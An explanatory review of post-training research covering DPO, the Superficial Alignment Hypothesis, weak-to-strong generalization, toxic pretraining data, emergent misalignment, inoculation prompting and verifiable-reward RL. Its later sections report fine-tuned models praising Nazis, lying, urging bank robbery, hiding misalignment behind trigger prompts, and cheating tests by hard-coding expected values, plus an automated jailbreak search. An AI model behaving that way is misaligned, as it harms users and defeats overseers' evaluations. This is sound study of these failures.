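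Models can also be trained on pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, but automatically collected pairs contain a lot of noise, such as irrelevant changes. In one study in the review, a model trained on hand-curated pairs did better on both security and correctness than one trained on an uncurated set about 19 times as large.

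## How fine-tuning selects better behaviour from a mixed pretraining corpus

The fine-tuning by Improta and colleagues probably improved a model's code by selecting among habits it had learned in pretraining. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of selection as crucial. A coding assistant should know common mistakes so that it can correct them, but it should write like the few good programmers in its corpus. If half of people believe a misconception, a model should know about it without repeating it in half of its answers on the subject.

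### Learning from examples

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts and write or choose a good response to each. They then train the model to predict each response from its prompt, with the same loss as in pretraining.

A small set of examples can have a wide effect because a base model's output is a weighted average over many kinds of writer. Suppose careful writers produced 10% of the corpus, and a careful writer is twice as likely as a careless one to write each example response. If all the responses are known to come from the same kind of writer, each one doubles the odds that the writer is careful. The odds rise from 1 to 9 before any examples to 1,024 to 9 after ten, a probability of about 99%.

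Fine-tuning can have a similar effect, because giving careful writers more weight lowers the loss on every example, while memorising a response lowers it on only one. The shift towards careful writers can therefore carry over to subjects that no example mentions.

### Learning from comparisons

People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. In the older form of preference training, they compare pairs of a model's answers, and a second model learns from their choices how to score answers. Reinforcement learning then uses those scores to train the first model, with a penalty for moving far from its starting probabilities.

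Rafailov and colleagues build on the known result that this procedure, carried out ideally, multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one, where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a careful answer starts at 10% and a careless one at 90%. If the careful answer scores one point more and β is 0.2, its odds increase 148-fold and its probability rises to 94%. The same one-point advantage would increase the odds of an answer that starts at one in a trillion by at most 148-fold, so that answer would remain practically absent.

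Their own method, usually called DPO, skips the scoring model and trains on the pairs directly. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β log [p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is a frozen copy of it from the start, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63 at β = 0.1. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence on each update.

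The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. It can decrease even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. It also does not measure how good the preferred answer is, which matters when all the available answers are poor.

### The case for selection

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 examples. Most came from Stack Exchange, Reddit and the how-to site wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 of the responses themselves.

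On 300 prompts, raters judged the model's answers to be as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. The model also responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, though only 13 of its fine-tuning examples dealt with harmful requests.

The quality of the fine-tuning examples still mattered. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers chosen for quality and style, and another on 2,000 unfiltered answers. ChatGPT rated the first model's responses half a point higher on a six-point scale.

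Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) provided more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had the chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 prompts and checked, at each token, what the base version would have written next. The base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and the openings of refusals. The base model usually ranked the words that carried the facts first.

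These percentages understate the difference, because the base model predicted each token with the chat model's answer up to that point as context. In a 100-token answer, the base model would rank about eight of the tokens fourth or lower, and one of them can determine the rest of the answer, as the first word of a refusal does.

Lin and colleagues also tried to get good answers without fine-tuning, by giving base models a prompt with a general instruction and three carefully styled examples. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or outperformed the fine-tuned versions on a varied set of 1,000 requests. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so the base models must already have been able to write such answers.

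### Evidence that fine-tuning adds ability

Both studies relied mainly on chat answers, where style matters a lot. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx instead measured whether answers were correct. They fine-tuned base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, multi-step questions or instruction following. About 100 examples were enough to teach the format, but reasoning errors kept falling with more examples.

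They also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The mathematics model solved 46.5% of new problems, and the other solved 14.7%. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the mathematics model's answers 0.24% of the time and the other model's 84.4%. Preference ratings of this kind can therefore fail to reflect a large difference in ability.

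Fine-tuning could also add facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after the model's pretraining data ended. Fine-tuning on these events raised the base model's accuracy on direct questions about them from 8% to 65%, but it reached only 37% on questions that required a second step. A model that had first been trained on multi-step questions about older events reached 81% on the direct questions and 55% on those requiring a second step.

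The new facts contradict the claim that all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. The improvement in mathematics is harder to interpret, because the extra examples may have made an existing ability more reliable instead of creating a new one. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) tries to define the claim by measuring the length of the shortest program that achieves a given score on a task. If a pretrained model already contains most of what a task requires, a short program should be enough to adapt it to the task.

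Programs of a few kilobytes were enough to get strong results from pretrained models in mathematics, translation and instruction following. With pretraining alone, strong results often required programs of megabytes or gigabytes, while later training brought the length below a kilobyte. On this account, pretraining makes good performance possible, and later training shortens the program needed to achieve it. This claim is weaker than the original hypothesis, because a gigabyte can contain a lot of new information.

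*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that no later training can bring out an ability that pretraining didn't provide. It reports that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples produced reasoning comparable to an early OpenAI reasoning model. Success with so few examples shows that the model already had most of that particular ability, but it doesn't rule out teaching the model a different ability with more examples.

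Whether a model trained on low-quality code or text can produce good output probably depends on what its later training contains. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that researchers should ask what information the training supplies, not which method it uses. Examples that contain information the base model lacks can lead to behaviour it would not otherwise produce. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), a little supervised fine-tuning taught a 1-billion-parameter model the form of an answer, and its reasoning improved later during training against a verifier.

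### Toxic text in pretraining

If later training selects among behaviours, removing bad text from pretraining may not be the best way to prevent bad output. A model that has read little toxic text may be less likely to write it, but also worse at recognising it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by pretraining versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. They trained every version on the same roughly 20 billion tokens of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%.

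They then applied several treatments and had the models continue prompts from Toxigen, a collection of benign and toxic statements about minority groups. Perspective API scored the results from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic text:

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
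| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering works much like Karvonen's skill vector. The researchers trained probes to distinguish toxic from harmless text, chose the 30 parts of the network where the probes worked best, and shifted the activations there away from toxicity as the model generated text. Weak steering barely affected the 4chan model's predictions of ordinary text, raising its loss from 2.62 to 2.65. Strong steering produced the lowest toxicity score but raised the loss much more, to 3.23.

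Li and colleagues attribute the result to how networks represent concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with another by 0.8, moving the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units along the other, which may damage unrelated abilities. With an overlap of 0.3, the side effect is much smaller.

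In a toy network with four dimensions and 12 patterns to represent, the overlap for a rare pattern fell sharply as the researchers added more examples of it. They didn't measure overlap directly in Olmo-1B, but probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none. The 4chan model also had more parts with especially accurate probes, which matters more for steering.

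This account fits steering best, since steering uses the direction explicitly. Preference training doesn't use it explicitly, but may also work better if the model can separate toxicity from everything else. Supervised fine-tuning had a much smaller effect, a difference of 1.7 points, possibly because it shows the model only good answers, while preference training also makes the rejected ones less likely.

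More toxic text did not always help. The steered models were least toxic with 10% 4chan text. Beyond that, their toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the steered model without 4chan text. After supervised fine-tuning or preference training, the lowest Toxigen score came at 15%. Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the right amount by experiment, and don't offer 10% as a general recommendation.

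The experiment gives limited support for advice about large models. The researchers trained only two models of each kind, all with 1 billion parameters and fewer than 26 billion training tokens. The models whose training data included 4chan posts were also trained on more text in total. 4chan posts are easy to recognise by their style, unlike subtle bugs or plausible falsehoods.

A further test gave weak evidence that toxic text may protect against attacks. The researchers used a program that searches for prompts that make a model give harmful answers. It succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests with the strongly steered 4chan model and 46% with the strongly steered clean model, a difference that could be due to chance.

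### The case for removing toxic text

Other results favour reducing the influence of toxic text during training. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) used influence functions to find the tokens that contributed most to toxic output and suppressed their effect. This reduced toxicity by up to a factor of ten compared with ordinary training, and up to a factor of three compared with methods such as DPO. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) cites similar evidence from Korbak and colleagues (2023), whose models of about 100 million parameters were less toxic when human preferences shaped pretraining than when they shaped only fine-tuning. Neither result shows how a model would behave if it learned from toxic text and was then steered.

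The last part of pretraining also seems to affect how well later safety training holds, even when that training is identical. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) ended pretraining with 500 million tokens of either ordinary web text or a safety corpus, then applied the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO in both cases. On one set of unsafe requests, the measured erosion of safety was 35.7 with the safety corpus and 51.2 with web text.

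Whether removal works may depend on what developers want to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering out text related to biological threats kept models from acquiring the knowledge, even when someone later tampered with them. But it notes that filters seem to give less lasting protection against toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. A plausible explanation is that a model has to read the facts behind a dangerous procedure somewhere, but can assemble an insult from ordinary words.

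*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports a parallel result for image generators. Models trained only on images that a filter had passed as safe still produced unsafe ones, apparently by combining harmless elements. Filtering lowered the rate of unsafe images, but fine-tuning on only safe images raised it again.

A developer can also rewrite toxic text to keep its information but not its wording. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite 100,000 pairs of 4chan messages in this way. But the rewritten messages would no longer teach a model to recognise the abuse, which was the benefit Li and colleagues wanted.

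### Learning from a weaker teacher

The examples used for fine-tuning can themselves be poor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when a strong model learns from a weak model's answers. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger base model on those labels, including its mistakes. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base model on correct labels.

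The experiment measured how much of the gap between the teacher's score and the student's score with correct labels was closed when the student was trained on the teacher's poor labels instead. If the teacher scores 60%, the student trained on its labels scores 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels scores 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only imitated its teacher would recover none.

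Students nearly always beat their teachers, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered over 40% when the teacher was only somewhat smaller, and almost nothing when it was tiny. When predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10%.

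Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model already represents the task well after pretraining, so the teacher's labels only have to indicate which task is wanted. Even if the teacher is often wrong about sentiment, its labels match sentiment better than they match anything else the strong model knows. There is only one teacher, so other sources can't cancel out its mistakes as they could in a vote.

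### When the student copies the errors

With unlimited labels and enough training, a student would learn to predict its teacher's labels perfectly, including the errors. In the experiments, students with much weaker teachers often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the labels. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap. But finding that moment requires correct labels, which aren't available in practice.

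Errors do the most harm when they follow an easily learned rule. In tests with different kinds of artificial mistakes, Burns and colleagues found that students did better when the errors were harder to imitate. Larger students also agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. In its review of the theory, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a similar condition, in which a student surpasses its teacher because it can't fit the teacher's mistakes.

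Developers can make a student model less likely to copy its teacher's errors by changing the loss. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When teacher and student were close in size, the added term helped little or did harm.

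Another approach is to discard labels that are probably wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether a label is correct, then trains the student only on the labels predicted to be correct. The student can then teach the next model. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, also stresses the teacher's quality, including how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and warns against training the student for too long.

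It may be harder for a student model to outperform human teachers than the small models that served as teachers in these experiments. The students were pretrained on a great deal of human text, which may have made it easy for them to predict what people think but gave them little practice in predicting a small model's errors. Pretraining text also contains common human mistakes, so a student could learn to predict what its human teachers would say, including their misconceptions. Good performance may also have been unusually easy to elicit in these experiments because people had already written competent answers to many of the test tasks.

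### Learning from pairs of poor answers

A model can improve by learning to prefer the better of two answers, even when both are worse than its own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which initially averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks, using pairs of answers from weaker models. Supervised fine-tuning on the better answer in each pair lowered the average to 56.1. Training with DPO to prefer the better answer to the worse one raised it to 64.5.

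A simpler experiment shows that the model learns a direction and not an example to match. A smaller Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. The researchers trained versions of it on answers with different numbers of headings:

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with three | 4.4 |
| Prefer three to two | 81.1 |
| Prefer two to three | 1.1 |
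| Prefer one answer with three to another with three | 6.1 |

The second result also shows that fine-tuning can take a preferred behaviour too far. The model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading because nothing in the comparisons showed where to stop.

A small calculation illustrates why the difference between two poor teachers can help. Suppose each input consists of two random numbers, and the right answer is "yes" if the first is positive. A model multiplies the numbers by two weights and answers "yes" if the sum is positive, so any weight on the second number causes errors:

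| Model | Weights | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.8 and 0.6 | 80% |
| Better teacher | 0.6 and 0.8 | 70% |
| Worse teacher | 0.28 and 0.96 | 59% |
| Student moved towards the better teacher | 1.4 and 1.4 | 75% |
| Student moved by the difference between the teachers | 1.12 and 0.44 | 88% |

The fourth row adds the better teacher's weights to the student's. The last row adds the better teacher's weights minus the worse teacher's, which removes most of the error the two teachers share. The method can fail if the better teacher has more of the student's error than the worse teacher does, despite being more accurate overall. Geng and colleagues prove that this is unlikely in models of this kind with many weights, because the teachers' errors are mostly unrelated to the student's.

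They also tested the idea on the training of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. Its developers had generated answers with much larger models and used GPT-4o to choose the best. Geng and colleagues instead paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, always marking the larger model's answer as preferred. Training on these pairs raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data.

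Training a student model on the difference in quality between two other models' answers doesn't always help. Training it to prefer a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to a 0.5-billion-parameter model's raised its average score by only 2.1 points, probably because even the better answers were much worse than the student's own. Training it to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. In those runs, both the preferred and the rejected answers became less likely during training, so the student may have been unlearning rejected answers that were better than its own.

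Developers have since used the method in complete models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further training its model to imitate a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning made it worse, but training it to prefer that reasoning to a much weaker model's made it better. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using the same kind of data on a model that activates only some of its parameters for each token. It reports that DPO lowered the model's accuracy until the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly across its parts.

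*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found much smaller gains when all the pairs came from the same two models. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter student on an existing preference dataset raised its average score by 3.2 points. Training it to prefer a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's answers to those of a 0.6-billion-parameter one raised the score by only 0.2, and some other combinations lowered it. A large quality gap between two models therefore doesn't guarantee that their answers differ in a way the student can use.

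## What fine-tuning on bad code or junk text does to a model

Fine-tuning a model only on bad text has a different effect from including bad text in pretraining. In pretraining, a file of insecure code is one among millions, and the model can lower its loss by learning in which contexts such code appears. If a developer then fine-tunes the model only on insecure code, the model minimizes its loss by writing insecure code every time. The fine-tuning data has no examples of careful code to counteract this, so a few thousand examples can change the model's default behavior.

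In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models they had fine-tuned on insecure code sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this effect emergent misalignment. An answer is misaligned in this sense, roughly, if it shows an intent to harm or control people or promotes illegal or unethical acts.

### Insecure code and two controls

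The dataset contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that had a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the resulting misalignment was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the original misalignment rate as 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

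*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original study. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset made the models misaligned on the standard questions.

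The second control used the same answers, so the code alone doesn't cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that a teacher's request explains the flaws without malice by the assistant. A model infers an author's skill from context in a similar way. Suppose a careless programmer leaves a flaw in 40% of functions and a malicious one in all of them. Twenty flawed functions in a row are then 91 million times as likely to come from the malicious programmer as from the careless one. But if the user asked for the flaws, an honest programmer would have supplied them too, so the examples are no evidence of malice. On this account, ordinary poor code should be less harmful, because its mixture of sound and flawed functions looks like carelessness.

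Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that the models trained on the teaching examples still wrote insecure code about as often as those trained on the original dataset. Some of the broader misalignment also remained. When Dubiński and colleagues worded the test questions like the teaching requests, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, though GPT-4o did so only 0.3%.

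### Characters learned in pretraining

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning on bad data and selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most. They then added each one to the original model's activations to see how its answers changed.

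Adding the feature with the strongest effect made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. In ordinary web text, this feature is most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned in pretraining to write characters who would write insecure code. Strengthening one of these characters makes insecure code more likely, which lowers the loss on every fine-tuning example, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. Bad advice had the same effect as bad code. After fine-tuning on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

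In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

However, changing the pretraining text may not be enough to prevent the effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models pretrained on different data, including one whose data was filtered and another whose data had extra text chosen to encourage good behaviour. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets.

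Some of the data that cause the effect also contain little obvious malice. Tan and colleagues produced it by training models on examples of harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model still treats these tastes as signs of bad intent, but it may instead be learning to play a contrary character. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises another explanation, that a general change in behaviour is more stable and gives a lower loss than a change limited to one task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the evidence for each explanation comes from different models and data, so the question remains open.

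### Reversing the effect with good data

A little good data removed most of the visible misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. But that model was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so examples from another field seem to have suppressed the broader misalignment without fully undoing the original training.

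Standard questions can also miss misalignment that remains after further training. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, which reduced its rate of misaligned answers to almost zero. They then added a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, telling the model to write its answers as Python strings. The rate rose to 0.41%, which is low but about ten times the rate without the instruction.

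Mixing good and bad data from the start left a much larger hidden effect. After fine-tuning on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the Python instruction was added. The model had learned to behave differently in contexts that resembled the bad examples.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how much we can learn from fast recoveries. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to erase the misalignment, but differences in the length of the training answers explained most of the apparent recovery. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

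### Attempts to replicate it

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but not in most open models. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two runs each, and had them complete 240 neutral sentence openings. For an opening about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, the DeepSeek-V3.1 model trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the one trained on insecure code wrote about hunting the person down with a gun.

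Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code in both runs. In the seven runs where the effect appeared, the models had already learned an average of 93% of the coding task. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can avoid the misalignment by stopping training earlier. But the task was to write insecure code, so a developer who didn't know about the flaws would still end up with a model that writes them.

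Other kinds of bad data do affect smaller models. All 12 became misaligned after fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, and stopping training early couldn't prevent this without losing much of the task performance. However, some test sentences concerned safety and harm, so the medical training was closer to the test than the code was. Every model in this study and in the one by Dubiński and colleagues came out in 2025 or earlier, so it's unclear how 2026 models would respond.

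### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

The teaching control suggests a safer way to train on flawed examples, which is to include an instruction asking for the flaw during training and leave it out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues call this inoculation prompting, as do Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

Tan and colleagues demonstrated the idea on answers to school mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them with different instructions, then asked it unrelated questions with only a neutral request to be concise:

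| Instruction during training | Answers in English capitals | Answers in ordinary Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always write in capitals | 0% | 96% |

With the first instruction, the model learned both habits together. With either of the other instructions, it mostly learned the habit that the instruction hadn't mentioned, although no training answer showed that habit alone. The result depended on the wording of the test. When the test didn't ask for a concise answer, only 35% of the answers in the second row were in English capitals.

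The instruction probably works by making the unwanted behaviour more likely before training begins. If an instruction to write insecure code raises the probability of an insecure answer from 1% to 50%, the loss on that answer starts much lower, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the instruction.

The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every insecure example. Schreiber and Goldstein report that this cut misaligned answers from about 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini. The inoculated models still wrote insecure code, presumably because the instruction described general malice rather than the flaws in the code. A more specific instruction saying that the model's code often contained subtle errors also reduced misalignment, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention the errors gave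 no protection.

Inoculation can even help a model learn to write good code from bad examples. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model only on solutions that cheated by returning the one value a visible test expected. They added a request for code that works only on that test. With two of the four versions of this request they tried, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. They think it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the examples without picking up the cheating.

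The method is sensitive to wording. In a test of flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions tended to work best when they already produced the unwanted behaviour before training. Such instructions are hard to find for models that refuse these requests, which may be why the ones in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) often failed to produce the behaviour. Inoculation also made a model worse at following instructions in one test on harmless Reddit data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that inoculation left two of six models more willing to misbehave on request.

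A larger drawback is that the unwanted behaviour can return when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 harmless facts from Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers. Inoculation usually brought this close to zero, but restoring the training instruction raised it to nearly 100%. Even an instruction with the opposite meaning sometimes had this effect. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), 12% to 32% of an inoculated model's answers were misaligned when a user typed the label for the bad trait. Replacing the label with an invented token that users can't type cut this to at most 8%.

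### Further training on junk posts

Junk text can harm a model even when it isn't malicious. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, continued the pretraining of four chat models on posts from Twitter, now X, then gave each a short round of instruction training. They defined junk in two ways. The first used popularity and length. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, shares and replies, while control posts had over 100 tokens and no likes, shares or replies. The second used content. GPT-4o-mini picked out superficial topics and attention-seeking style, and its labels matched human judges' on 76% of posts.

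These are the results for Llama 3 8B. Higher is better in the first two rows and worse in the last two:

| Test | Before | Long, ignored posts | Short, popular posts | Good content | Junk content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with written reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Use of long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
| Risk on harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
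| Psychopathy questionnaire | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 25.8 | 46.1 |

The short, popular posts totaled about 1.2 million tokens, less than a ten-millionth of Llama 3's pretraining data. On the science questions, the models' main fault was cutting their reasoning short or skipping it. More instruction training and further pretraining on clean text improved the scores but didn't fully restore them.

In the table, posts with good content also raised the risk on harmful requests almost as much as junk did, so that loss seems to come from further training on any posts. Such training may erase part of the developer's original fine-tuning, which a short round of instruction training can't replace. This could also be why clean data failed to restore the original scores. Under the first definition, junk posts differ from the others in both length and popularity, and training on posts of under 30 tokens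 could easily make a model worse at using long texts. Xing and colleagues nevertheless report that popularity predicted the decline better than length did. They caution that their results cover only Twitter posts and the models they tested, the largest of which had 8 billion parameters.

When junk was defined by content, having 20% better posts in the mix was enough to protect Llama's reasoning. It scored 77.6 on the science questions with 80% junk, slightly above its original score, and fell to 67.7 only when all the posts were junk. When junk was defined as short, popular posts, the score declined gradually and had already dropped to 64.1 with 80% junk.

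## How checkable rewards take a model beyond its training data

Fine-tuning on examples makes a model's output more like the examples, whether they are good or bad. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't need example solutions, because a verifier scores the model's own attempts. The verifier might be a set of unit tests, a proof checker, or a program that compares the final number with a known answer. People still have to provide the problems and a way to check answers, but the quality of the training corpus doesn't limit the reward signal.

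### The training loop

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a setup in which an attempt scores 1 if its final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. One common version of the training has three steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at each problem, for example eight.
2. The verifier scores them.
3. The training program compares each score with the group's average. It makes attempts above the average more likely and attempts below it less likely.

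If two of the eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

This loop can correct a mistake that most programmers in the corpus make. If nine out of ten make the same error in a certain task, a model that only imitates them will usually make it too. A verifier rewards only the correct version, so training can push the probability of that version towards 100%, however common the error was in the corpus.

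The correct version does have to turn up sometimes. If a model solves a problem with probability p in one try, it solves it at least once in k independent tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, it has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in eight tries and an 87% chance in 100. The model would learn nothing from most groups of eight tries, but a long training run would still produce plenty of successes. If the model solved the problem only once in a billion tries, the run would probably produce none.

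DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero started with only the rules and became even stronger. Yue and colleagues note that such successes inspired the belief that language models could also discover new ways of reasoning by learning from checkable rewards. But a game of Go has a winner even if both sides play at random, so a program gets useful scores from the start. Random tokens almost never form a correct proof, so a language model needs pretraining to produce its first successes.

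A verifier's mistakes matter most when successes are rare. Suppose a model is right 2% of the time, and the verifier accepts every right attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 20 right ones and 49 wrong ones, so only 29% of the accepted attempts are right. If the model were right half the time, 95% of the attempts the same verifier accepts would be right.

### New ability or more frequent success

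Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or only makes their rare successes more frequent. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 also counts problems that the model solves only occasionally.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given a single try, but the original models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries per problem and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 tries. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while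 the share solved at least once in 256 tries fell.

An example with two problems shows how both can happen at once:

| | Problem A, one try | Problem B, one try | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more reliable on the first problem, but it has lost its rare solution to the second.

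With many tries, a model may also reach the right number through faulty reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K questions that the models had answered. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 questions and for 23 of the trained model's 25, so lucky guesses don't explain the base model's success on these questions. They conclude that the base model's abilities still limit the trained model's. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, raised accuracy at every number of tries.

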